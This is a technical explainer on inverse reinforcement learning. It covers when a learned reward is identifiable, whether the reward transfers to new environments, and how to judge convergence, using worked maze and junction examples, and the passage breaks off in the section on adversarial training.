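# Inverse reinforcement learning: when a learned reward has converged, and whether it works in new environments

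## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what transfer would mean

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from demonstrations of its behaviour, such as the routes that taxi drivers took across a city. The inferred goal is expressed as a reward function, which gives a number to each state, action or transition, and the agent tries to maximise the total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer can easily reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but keeping a safe gap in front and behind needs further tuning,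 while recordings of real drivers merging already exist and could serve as demonstrations.

People who fit a reward to such recordings usually want to do more than reproduce the recorded behaviour. They want to optimise the reward in a new environment, where nobody has observed the expert, and get sensible behaviour there. Whether that works depends on how the two environments differ and on what counted as fitting the reward.

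### A maze as a decision process

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. One example is a maze of 49 cells, the size that Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) used in some of their experiments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are four moves and a wait. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A step east leads one cell east unless a wall blocks it, and on a slippery floor it might lead somewhere else. Moving a wall therefore changes the dynamics. In the paper's mazes, the agent earns reward for reaching one of three goal cells and waiting there, and the experimenters drew each goal's value at random between 0 and 1. Many models add a discount factor, γ, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a goal ten steps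 away counts for about a third of its value.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the discounted total of the rewards it collects. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Human demonstrators rarely manage that, so most current methods assume a soft-optimal policy instead, which maximises the return plus an entropy bonus, a payment for keeping the choice of action random. Better actions become more likely under it without becoming certain:

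$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')$$

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted expected V of the next state. If a junction offers two corridors with Q values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time. With a gap of 10, it would almost never take the worse one, so the overall size of the rewards controls how consistently the agent chooses the better action. Gleave and Toyer (2022) give the practical reason for the assumption in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Every possible demonstration has some probability under the model, so a single wrong turn cannot rule out a reward.

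### Why infer a reward at all

A program could copy what the expert does in each cell without inferring a reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem of extracting a reward from optimal behaviour, both to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They regarded the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

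Arora and Doshi, who credit the argument to Russell, argue that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a policy unusable, and that there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies after the same change, and if the environment gains new states, the reward probably only needs to be extended to cover them. In the maze, a copied policy amounts to instructions like "go east at this junction". If someone blocks the east corridor, that instruction is useless, but the north-west goal is still worth 0.8, and a planner with the new map can find another route to it.

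Later authors repeat this motive more cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025), call transferability the main strength of learning a reward, but say that it holds "ideally". Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), note that many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the one that IRL returns need not lead to the expert's choices under new dynamics. Ng and Russell had already called this degeneracy a key issue. The argument for transfer concerns the expert's true reward, so it applies to a learned reward only as far as the two agree.

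### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Most later work builds on or reacts to maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. In its basic form, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). A feature might indicate that a cell is a goal or is muddy, or there might be one indicator per cell. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of those features along its trajectories. If a learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, the learner earns the same return as the expert under any weights, including the unknown true ones. Many policies can meet that condition, and the method picks the one whose actions are most random, to avoid assuming anything beyond the data. Solving this constrained problem yields a soft-optimal policy, and the multipliers that enforce the matching are the reward weights θ.

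The computation is a loop:

1. Guess the weights. With all of them at zero, the soft-optimal policy chooses evenly among the actions.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, working backwards from the last time step with the two formulas for Q and V.
3. Run that policy forward through the dynamics and total up its discounted features.
4. Subtract these totals from the expert's. Raise the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the learner does, and lower the weight of any that the expert collects less of.
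5. Go back to the second step, until some stopping condition holds.

Gleave and Toyer show that the same loop is maximum likelihood estimation, a search for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of each action is Q − V, and Q contains the V of the next state. Added up along a trajectory, the intermediate V terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-V_\theta(s_0)+\text{constant}$$

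The first term grows when the expert's own path earns more. Left alone, it would push every reward up without limit. The second term, the soft value of the starting cell, charges for that, because it also rises when the routes that the expert declined become more attractive. The cancellation is exact only if the transitions in the demonstrations occur in the proportions that the dynamics dictate, so with few demonstrations on a slippery floor it is an approximation. The gradient is the comparison in the fourth step:

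$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With one weight per cell, each component is the expert's discounted visits to that cell minus the learner's. If the expert's discounted visits to a corridor cell total 0.8 and the learner's total 0.3, that cell's weight increases in proportion to the difference, 0.5. The formula also works when the reward is a neural network. The feature-matching argument does not apply in that case, but Gleave and Toyer note that the method still seems to work well in practice.

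The causal version differs from an older one, from 2008, when the dynamics involve chance. The older version scores whole trajectories by their total reward. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a safe two-step path to its goal, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The older version treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome for a fixed penalty of log 2, so it can predict that a sensible agent takes the shortcut. The causal version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two versions coincide in a maze without slipping.

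The second step takes the most computation because it requires planning again in every round, with known dynamics and a complete list of states. Adversarial IRL replaces that exact planning with a classifier. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train the classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's. It has the form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where f is a learned function and π is the learner's own probability for the action. The learner then improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, or f plus an entropy bonus. It collects new trajectories, the classifier trains again, and the cycle repeats. This doesn't require known dynamics, as long as the learner can act in the environment. If training reaches its optimum, the classifier outputs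 one half everywhere and f equals the log-probability of the expert's action, so Fu and colleagues split f into parts and intend one of them to serve as the reward. Behavioural cloning, unlike both methods, has no reward. It is supervised learning on pairs of states and actions, and it needs neither the dynamics nor access to the environment. It returns only a policy, so there is no reward to optimise again when the maze changes.

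### Four meanings of "generalise"

The mildest test of transfer keeps the map and changes where the agent starts. Arora and Doshi define generalisation in this sense, as extrapolation to new starting states and to states and actions missing from the demonstrations, and they suggest withholding a few trajectories to measure it. This tests whether the reward is sensible in cells that the expert seldom crossed. Changing the goal is a harder test, because the goal is usually part of the reward. If the learned reward is large at the old goal cell, the agent will keep walking there until somebody moves that value by hand, and only the rest of the reward, such as a penalty for mud, carries over.

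Changing the walls or making the floor slippery keeps the cells the same but changes the consequences of actions. Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. A learned reward may not have this property. Villin and colleagues tested transfer to new dynamics on randomly generated decision processes with 20 states and 5 actions. Two of the methods they compared, a version of IRL and behavioural cloning, each learned from 100 expert trajectories in a single environment. Both were then judged by a harsh standard, their worst result over 1,000 unseen dynamics. Behavioural cloning did slightly better on both types of training set, falling short of the best achievable return by 0.20 on one and 0.15 on the other, compared with 0.24 and 0.18 for policies optimised for the IRL reward.

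A reward that is a list of numbers, one per cell, does not apply to an entirely new maze, however accurate the list is. To transfer, the reward has to be defined in terms of features that both mazes share. *Maximum margin planning*, an early method that Arora and Doshi review, learns a single set of feature weights from demonstrations that may each have their own states, actions and transitions. The result depends on the choice of features. If the expert avoids a corridor because it is dark, and darkness is not a feature, the method will penalize some other feature of the corridor instead, and that error will carry over to the new maze.

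Finally, a reward learned from one person may have to describe another. If two drivers want different things, the first driver's reward is wrong for the second. But they may also want the same things and differ in how reliably they act on them. It is hard to separate these cases with the soft-optimal model, because multiplying every reward by a constant changes how random the predicted behaviour is. A careless driver with ordinary preferences can look like a careful one who hardly minds which road to take.

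Success in one of these tests is weak evidence of success in the others. Held-out trajectories from the same person in the same maze test little besides generalization to unseen starts. A per-cell reward may still work after a wall moves but be useless in another building. A feature-based reward may work on ten road networks but for only one kind of driver. A reward that passes two tests separately may still fail when both changes occur together. *ConTraIRL* (2026) studies targets that combine a goal and a set of dynamics that appear in the demonstrations separately but never together. A reward learned from the observed pairings can encode something specific to them and then fail on the new one.

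### Three questions inside "has it converged?"

The question of whether a learned reward has converged may only be about whether the optimiser has stopped. Published training loops don't specify when to stop; Gleave and Toyer, for example, end theirs at an unspecified "stopping condition". For a linear reward with exact planning, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, and a zero gradient means that the learned policy's feature expectations match those of the demonstrations. Convergence is harder to establish in adversarial training, because two models are trained against each other and, as Gleave and Toyer note, they are not guaranteed in general to reach the global optimum.

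The gradient can reach zero even when the policy doesn't match the expert's behaviour, because a zero gradient means only that their totals for the chosen features are equal. Suppose that the only feature is the number of steps, and the expert always takes the left of two equally long corridors. A learner that splits its trips between the corridors matches the expert's step total exactly. That is harmless if the expert cared only about steps, but it is a mistake if the right-hand corridor has a hazard that the features leave out. A policy can also be poor when the reward it was trained on is good, because the reinforcement learning stopped too soon.

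Matching the expert also does not show that the learned reward is right. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm terminates with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, although it may never recover that function. Villin and colleagues therefore report two measurements for their mazes, the loss of true return (regret) and the distance between the learned and true reward weights. They can measure both because they wrote the true reward themselves.

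Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme case in which the reward is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, log π(a | s). This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, so no optimiser could improve the likelihood. But because the probabilities sum to one, the formulas for Q and V give V = 0 in every state. That holds under any dynamics, so the soft-optimal policy for this reward is the old policy in every maze. If the expert went east from a particular spot 95 times in 100, and a wall now blocks that way, the agent will still walk into the wall 95 times in 100.

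## Checking which rewards the demonstrations can determine

The true reward fits the expert exactly as well as the log-probability reward does, so more training on the same demonstrations would not favour either. When several rewards tie for the best fit, a converged optimiser has reached one of them, and which one may depend on incidental details such as the starting weights. There is then no single correct reward for it to converge to. The first step is therefore to work out which rewards the demonstrations could distinguish. This takes no training, because the answer depends on the environment, the form of the reward and the assumed model of the expert.

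Some ties between rewards don't affect the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines data as good enough for a task if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result in that task. Demonstrations from an optimal or soft-optimal expert meet this criterion for planning in the original maze, but often fail it for planning in a different maze.

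### What one environment leaves open

The simplest ambiguities are constants and scale. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration, and that rescaling a reward does not change behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change behaviour either, unless the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose that a goal two steps away gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, with γ = 0.9. If every step gives an extra 0.2, wandering for ever is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, which is more than the 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28 for reaching the goal.

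Potential shaping is a larger source of ambiguity. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

At each step, shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a long trajectory these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route from the starting state s₀. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, may produce a suboptimal policy.

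Someone fitting a reward usually does know more, because they know the dynamics of the training maze. For a soft-optimal expert in one known environment, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) derived the complete set of rewards that fit. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid s,a}\big[v(s')\big]$$

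Here π is the expert's policy, λ is the weight on the entropy bonus (1 in the earlier formulas), and v is any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward that makes π soft-optimal, and v is then the soft value function for that reward. In a maze of 49 cells, v therefore has 49 free values, one per cell. Setting them all to zero gives the log-probability reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of people making a series of choices.

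If we don't know how random the expert is, behaviour alone cannot determine the scale of the reward, because doubling both λ and the reward in the formula leaves the policy unchanged in every environment. The unknown scale doesn't affect planning if the planner uses the λ that goes with the reward. It matters when somebody adds a term in other units, such as a fuel cost, or compares the rewards of two drivers.

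Skalse and colleagues extend the analysis to other kinds of data and to rewards that may depend on the next state. All of their results assume unlimited data:

| Data | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| A soft-optimal policy, λ known | Potential shaping, and how the reward of an action divides among its possible next states |
| Trajectories from a soft-optimal policy, λ known | The same, plus the reward for any transition that the agent can never reach |
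| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Trajectories from such an optimal policy | The same in visited states, and almost everything in unvisited ones |

On a slippery floor, the demonstrations cannot determine how reward is divided among the possible next states. If a step east succeeds 80% of the time, a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping has the same average as 0 for arriving and 4 for slipping, so both fit the expert's choices equally well. The table also shows that an expert who makes mistakes is more informative than a perfect one. If the expert takes the worse corridor 27% of the time, one can calculate how much worse it is, whereas an expert who never takes it reveals only that it is worse. A soft-optimal expert eventually reaches every reachable cell, but a few hundred trajectories from the same starting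 corner may miss some cells, leaving their rewards as undetermined as those of unreachable ones.

These identifiability results assume that the model of the expert is correct. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats a wrong model as a separate problem and thinks it can never be eliminated entirely. If a driver takes a slow road out of habit, a method that assumes soft-optimal behaviour will infer that the driver likes the road, and the identifiability results don't rule out this error.

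### A reward that fits one maze and fails in the next

A small example shows how shaping can ruin transfer. From a junction S, the agent can enter corridor L on the left or corridor R on the right. In the training maze, only L leads to the goal G. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best return is 1 from L, 0.9 from S and 0.81 from R, since an agent in R has to go back through S.

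Suppose IRL returns a table of advantages. The advantage of an action is the return from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards, minus the best return available from that state. For R-forward, which runs into a wall and wastes a step, the advantage is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081.

| State and action | Result in the training maze | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-left | L | 0 | 0 |
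| S-right | R | 0 | −0.171 |
| L-forward | G | 1 | 0 |
| L-back | S | 0 | −0.19 |
| R-forward | R (blocked) | 0 | −0.081 |
| R-back | S | 0 | 0 |

In the training maze, optimizing this table reproduces the expert's behavior exactly, because the best action in every state has zero reward and every other action has a negative reward. Training could realistically produce such a reward, since the log-probabilities that adversarial IRL learns at its optimum are the soft version of this table. Fu and colleagues call such a reward heavily "entangled" because it scores each action by what was optimal in the training environment.

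If the far end of L is now blocked and the far end of R is opened, an agent that optimises the learned table still goes left, because that has a learned reward of 0. It then keeps trying to move forward into the wall, because L-forward also has a learned reward of 0. Its learned return is 0, whereas reaching the goal through R would give −0.171 + 0.9 × (−0.081) = −0.244. Staying at the wall is therefore optimal under the learned rewards, but it gives a true return of 0 when 0.9 was possible.

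The learned table is the true reward plus shaping, with each state's best return in the training maze as its potential. Shaping is harmless under any dynamics if γΦ(s') is calculated from the state that the agent actually enters. The table fails because it calculates this term from the old next state and stores the result under the action. If the reward keeps the formula instead, each push at the wall in L now leads from L to L and scores 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, so going left and pushing forever is worth −0.9. Going right scores −0.171, and stepping from R into G scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, for a discounted total of 0. Going to the goal is therefore better by 0.9, the same margin as under the true reward.

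Even the unshaped reward fails in the new maze if it is written as a state-action table. An entry of 1 for L-forward gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it pushes against the wall.

A bigger table, with a separate entry for every next state, would not necessarily transfer. The agent never moves from L to L in the training maze, so the demonstrations don't constrain that entry. The shaping formula gives −0.1, but a learner that can set each entry freely could put any number there. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this, which covers any true reward that may depend on the next state and any two sets of dynamics. For every state and action where the dynamics differ, and for any number one chooses, some reward fits the training data perfectly and has that number as its expected value in the new environment. Transfer therefore requires an assumption about the form of the reward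 that the demonstrations cannot supply.

### Restricting the reward to states

Fu and colleagues propose assuming that the reward depends only on the current state. In the two-corridor maze, this means rewarding the agent for being in G rather than for the move that gets it there. A state-only reward has no entry for L-forward, so it cannot encode that L-forward used to be a good choice.

Their Theorem 5.1 applies when the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state. If the learned reward gives the right soft-optimal policy in the training environment, and the dynamics satisfy a condition called decomposability, then the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant and transfers to all other dynamics.

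Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. Decomposability holds if chains of these links connect every state to every other. In the two-corridor training maze, the agent can reach L or R from S, which links L with R, and it can reach G or S from L, which links G with S. The blocked move connects these two pairs by linking R with S, because from R the agent can either stay there or move to S.

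Without blocked moves or a wait action, mazes on a square grid generally fail the condition. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every step goes from black to white or back, so no black cell is linked with a white one. If the agent keeps moving for ever and γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every black cell and subtracting 0.9 from that of every white cell doesn't change which paths are best, because the discounted additions have the same total along every path from a given starting cell. But if the next maze allows waiting, an agent with this reward can stand on a black cell and collect the extra 1 every turn. Fu and colleagues note that adding a self-transition at each state can satisfy the condition, as long as every state is reachable from every other.

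The proof has a gap when the dynamics involve chance. Two state-only rewards that give the same policy can differ only by shaping whose average next potential is the same for every action. If moves are certain, it follows that all the possible next states have the same potential, as the proof requires. But as Kang points out in analysing adversarial IRL, two random outcomes can have the same average without being equal. One action might lead to a potential of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another to a potential of 1 for certain. Rolland and colleagues give a test that works for both deterministic and random dynamics. It uses a matrix formed by subtracting each action's transition matrix from that of the first action and stacking the differences. A state-only reward, if one exists, is identifiable up to a constant when the rank of this stack is one less than the number of states. The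 two-corridor maze has four states and a rank of 3, so it passes.

Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward that is right under all dynamics must be state-only. Fu and colleagues support it with a three-state example in which a state-action reward table sends the agent to the wrong state forever once two actions swap their effects. The conclusion holds for such tables because, under dynamics where every action leads to the same place, a true state-only reward gives no reason to prefer any action, so the table must not give one either. But the theorem's wording also covers rewards that depend on the next state, which is too broad, since shaping based on the actual next state still transfers.

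Restricting the reward to states causes problems if the expert cares about actions. Suppose that one exit from a cell is a steep ramp and the others are flat. A state-only reward can't penalise taking the ramp itself. It can lower the reward of the cell at the top, but that also penalises an agent who arrives there by a flat route. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, Fu and colleagues' method scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only one, below the 988.4 they list for random behaviour. The gap was much smaller on their three other tasks. None of these runs involved transfer, so the loss came from the fit alone. They do not investigate the cause, and a true reward that depends on actions is only one possible explanation.

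One can check whether the true reward is state-only before relying on that assumption. If it is, some v in the formula for the complete set gives the same reward for all the actions in a cell. With 49 cells and five actions, that requirement is 196 equations in 49 unknowns, so if the true reward depends on actions, usually no v satisfies them all. With only two actions, there are as many unknowns as equations, and the check has little power.

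Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity in another way, by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Kang gives the example of a model of bus maintenance, where the fixed action is replacing the engine, at a cost that the modeller specifies in advance. In a maze the action might be waiting, with a reward of zero. Waiting leaves the agent in the same cell, so the formula reduces to

$$v(s)=\frac{-\lambda\log\pi(\text{wait}\mid s)}{1-\gamma}$$

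With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a cell where the expert waits 1% of the time has a value of about 46. Once v is known, the same formula gives the reward of every other action. Kang calls this condition a normalisation and not a restriction, which is true for fitting the demonstrations, because some reward in the set always meets it. For transfer, the reward fixed for waiting has to be correct. If waiting has a negative reward in some cells, or a positive reward in a goal cell, the method returns a shaped version of the true reward in a state-action table, which is what failed in the two corridors.

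### Counting the directions that choices can reveal

Most applied work builds the reward from a few weighted features instead of fitting a separate number for each state and action. This shrinks the set of candidate rewards, and the question becomes which combinations of weights the demonstrations determine. econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), part of the documentation for a software package that fits such models, shows a quick way to check this with a worked example. The grid has 64 cells, five actions (four moves and staying put) and an absorbing goal in one corner, and the discount factor is 0.95. The reward combines a penalty of 0.1 per step, a bonus of 10 for a move that reaches the goal, and a small penalty for distance from the goal.

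An expert's choice depends on differences between actions, so a better check than routine collinearity testing subtracts a reference action's features from those of each action in the same state, then computes the rank of the result. Here the rank is 1, because only the goal bonus ever differs between two actions in the same cell. A routine collinearity check would miss this, since the three features are linearly independent and their matrix has rank 3. The documentation therefore omits the fitted weights and the regret figures, on the grounds that transferring an unidentified reward is not meaningful. It also attributes training problems to the ambiguity, because maximum causal entropy IRL can drift along the undetermined directions. In one of three runs, its policy collapsed.

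The advice to look at differences between actions is sound, but this check covers only the immediate reward. The current distance is the same for all five actions, but the action determines the distance on the next turn, so a larger distance penalty makes the agent hurry. The claim in econirl that the step and distance features cancel out of every choice probability is therefore too strong.

The formula for the complete set of rewards gives an exact test. A combination of weights is undetermined if its contribution to the reward can be written as v(s) − γE[v(s')] for some v. Only one combination in this grid meets that condition. If the agent receives the bonus once, on arrival, then adding 0.1 to every step outside the goal and 1.9 to the bonus raises the discounted total of every route by exactly 2, including routes that never arrive. When λ is known, the agent's choices determine the other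 two independent combinations of the three weights, including the distance weight.

The quick check can also err in the other direction. A feature that measures the discounted change in distance to the goal differs between actions, so it would raise the rank, but it is pure shaping and has no effect on behaviour.

For larger problems, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With a linear reward, it measures how far the learner's feature expectations move when the weights change. If changing the weights in some direction does not move them, the demonstrations cannot determine the weights in that direction. Small but nonzero curvature means the evidence is weak rather than absent. The paper proves that the squared error in the weights, multiplied by the curvature, shrinks in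 proportion to one over the number of trajectories. By that bound, estimating the weights in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature takes about a hundred times as many trajectories for the same accuracy.

All of these tests require the dynamics, and they can give wrong results when the dynamics are estimated. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations. Sampling noise will usually turn a rank-deficient matrix into a full-rank one, so checking for singular values near zero is safer than relying on the computed rank.

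### Choosing among the rewards that remain

If the test finds free directions, a second training environment can remove some of them. Without one, the remaining option is to assume more about the reward. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) do this for rewards that change over time. These rewards are more ambiguous because each time step adds its own free value function. They look for the simplest reward that explains the expert's policy.

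One version looks for the reward that changes least often. The algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as a single fixed reward can explain the policy. When none can, it records a switch and starts a new interval. Shehab and colleagues prove that this algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds the fewest switches possible. They don't guarantee that it finds the true reward, because several fixed rewards may fit an interval and the algorithm picks one of them.

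The other version assumes that the rewards at all time steps are mixtures of a few unknown features. A matrix of these rewards, with one column per time step, therefore has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so this version minimises a convex substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

The switching method was tested on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 time steps, with five true switches. It found all five when given the expert's exact policy. When given demonstrations instead, it needed 8 million trajectories to find all five every time, and few real data sets come close to that size, even for a grid this small. It found 3.5 switches on average with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. It tends to find too few because, when the estimate of the policy is noisy, explanations with fewer switches also fit.

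They also tested whether a reward learned with the low-rank method transfers to new environments. They learned the reward in an open grid, where the agent's preference for a "home" cell and a "water" cell drifted over time, then optimised it in one grid with added barriers and another with sticky cells. They scored each resulting policy by the log-likelihood it gave to trajectories from the truly optimal policy, so higher is better. In the grid with barriers, the learned reward scored −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for an older maximum entropy method. In the sticky grid, the learned reward scored −1.244, against −1.222 for the true reward and −1.328 for the older method.

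The transfer is impressive, particularly because the learned reward could depend on actions. But the conditions favoured the method. It received the expert's exact policy instead of demonstrations, the true reward had two features, and the older method could only learn a reward that stays fixed over time. If an expert's reward has many small components, the simplest reward that fits the demonstrations will differ from it, and a perfect fit in the training maze will not reveal the difference.

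## Deciding when training has converged

Most training loops stop when some measure falls below a threshold or stops changing. Possible measures include the feature-expectation gap, the gradient, the change in the weights and the held-out log-likelihood, and one can be good while another is bad. An example with a single junction is small enough to calculate all four by hand.

### One junction and two experts

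An expert reaches a junction, turns left or right, and the episode ends. Let t be the extra reward for going left. A soft-optimal agent goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the expert goes left 90% of the time, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

$$0.9-\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is the expert's rate of left turns minus the learner's. The difference is zero at t = ln 9, about 2.20. Training raises t when it is below that value and lowers it when it is above, so t settles there.

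If the expert always goes left, the gradient is 1/(1 + eᵗ), which is positive for every t. No finite reward fits best, so training would raise t forever without a stopping rule. But the gradient shrinks as t grows and eventually falls below any tolerance, so the choice of tolerance determines the learned reward. Training stops at t = 4.6 with a tolerance of 0.01, at 9.2 with 0.0001, and at 13.8 with 0.000001. A plot of t looks almost flat by then, because t grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

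All three rewards predict a left turn at this junction at least 99% of the time, so the difference hardly matters until the environment changes. If a new toll on the left road subtracts 7 units of reward, an agent with t = 5 takes that road 12% of the time, while an agent with t = 10 takes it 95% of the time.

Small data sets often cause this problem. An expert who goes left with probability 0.9 has a 12% chance of going left on twenty visits in a row.

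The usual remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty such as (c/2)t² from the average log-likelihood. For the expert who always goes left, the gradient becomes 1/(1 + eᵗ) − ct, which reaches zero at t = 3.4 if c = 0.01 and at t = 5.2 if c = 0.001. Training now converges, but the penalty largely determines where. Adding it amounts to assuming in advance that t is probably close to zero, and so that the expert is less consistent than the data suggest. With c = 0.01, the penalty also lowers the estimate for the 90% expert from 2.20 to about 2.0, although that estimate would have converged without it. Capping the size of the weights also makes training converge, but the estimate for the always-left expert is then the cap itself.

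Regularisation also hides ambiguity. If the demonstrations cannot determine some combination of weights, the likelihood is flat in that direction and only the penalty moves the weights along it. Training still converges to a unique value for that combination, but the demonstrations contain no evidence for it.

### What the usual criteria establish

For a linear reward, the gradient is the feature-expectation gap, so these two criteria are the same. The gap also bounds the loss of return. If its length is ε and the true weights have length at most 1, the learner's true return is within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm relies on this bound. It keeps a list of policies, and in each round it finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. It then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when the largest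 margin is ε or less. Whatever the true weights are, some policy on the list then has a return within ε of the expert's, and a suitable mixture of the policies is within ε for all weights at once. The final weights are the ones that most favoured the expert over the list, so they need not resemble the true reward.

The tolerance has to suit the scale of the discounted feature totals, which depends on γ. A feature present at every step has a discounted total of 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, so a gap of 0.1 is 1% of the range in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

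When the reward is a neural network, a zero gradient shows only that the weights are at a stationary point, which may be a poor local optimum. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gradient of its reward objective goes to zero on average, and describes this as the strongest guarantee available without assuming convexity.

The gradient is also wrong if the learner's policy is not yet soft-optimal for the current reward. Suppose the expert goes left 90% of the time and the current reward is t = 5, for which the soft-optimal policy goes left 99.3% of the time. If reinforcement learning has only brought the learner to 90%, the measured gap is zero, and the loop stops with a t more than twice as large as it should be.

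The change in the reward parameters is a weaker criterion, because it depends on the step size. If the training schedule keeps shrinking the steps, the parameters will stop moving whether or not they are near a solution. A small change implies a nearby solution only if the update is a contraction, meaning that each round reduces the distance between any two starting points to at most a fixed fraction q < 1 of what it was. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) gives assumptions under which its updates have this property. For a contraction, the remaining distance to the solution is at most q/(1 − q) times the last change, which is 9 times at q = 0.9 and 99 times at q = 0.99. For the always-left expert, q approaches 1 as t grows, so no multiple of the last change bounds the distance.

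Held-out log-likelihood measures how well the model predicts expert actions that it did not train on, but its best possible value is usually unknown. For the 90% expert, that value is −0.325 per choice, and a model that tosses a coin scores −0.693. If a real curve levels off at −0.40, the expert may be that random, the reward may lack a feature, or the optimiser may have stalled. Held-out data are more useful for detecting rewards that grow without limit. If the training data contain only left turns but one held-out choice in 100 is a right turn, the score falls from −0.057 at t = 5 to −0.100 at t = 10, so keeping the version with the best held-out score would stop the growth. But held-out data from the same maze cannot distinguish the true reward from the log-probability reward.

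Comparing runs with different random seeds tests whether the result depends on the starting weights or the order of the data. A linear reward with exact planning and a quadratic penalty has only one solution, so disagreement means a bug or an unfinished run. Two neural rewards may differ only by shaping, so comparing their policies first makes sense. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the runs use the same demonstrations, features and penalty. If they all start with weights near zero, the weights may stay near zero in directions that the demonstrations cannot determine.

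### Why adversarial training has no natural stopping point

In adversarial IRL, the obvious place to stop is where the classifier can no longer tell the learner from the expert. If the two visit a state equally often, the best possible classifier outputs π_E/(π_E + π) for an action, where π_E is the expert's probability of taking it and π is the learner's. This equals one half everywhere when the policies match. Putting one half into the classifier's formula gives

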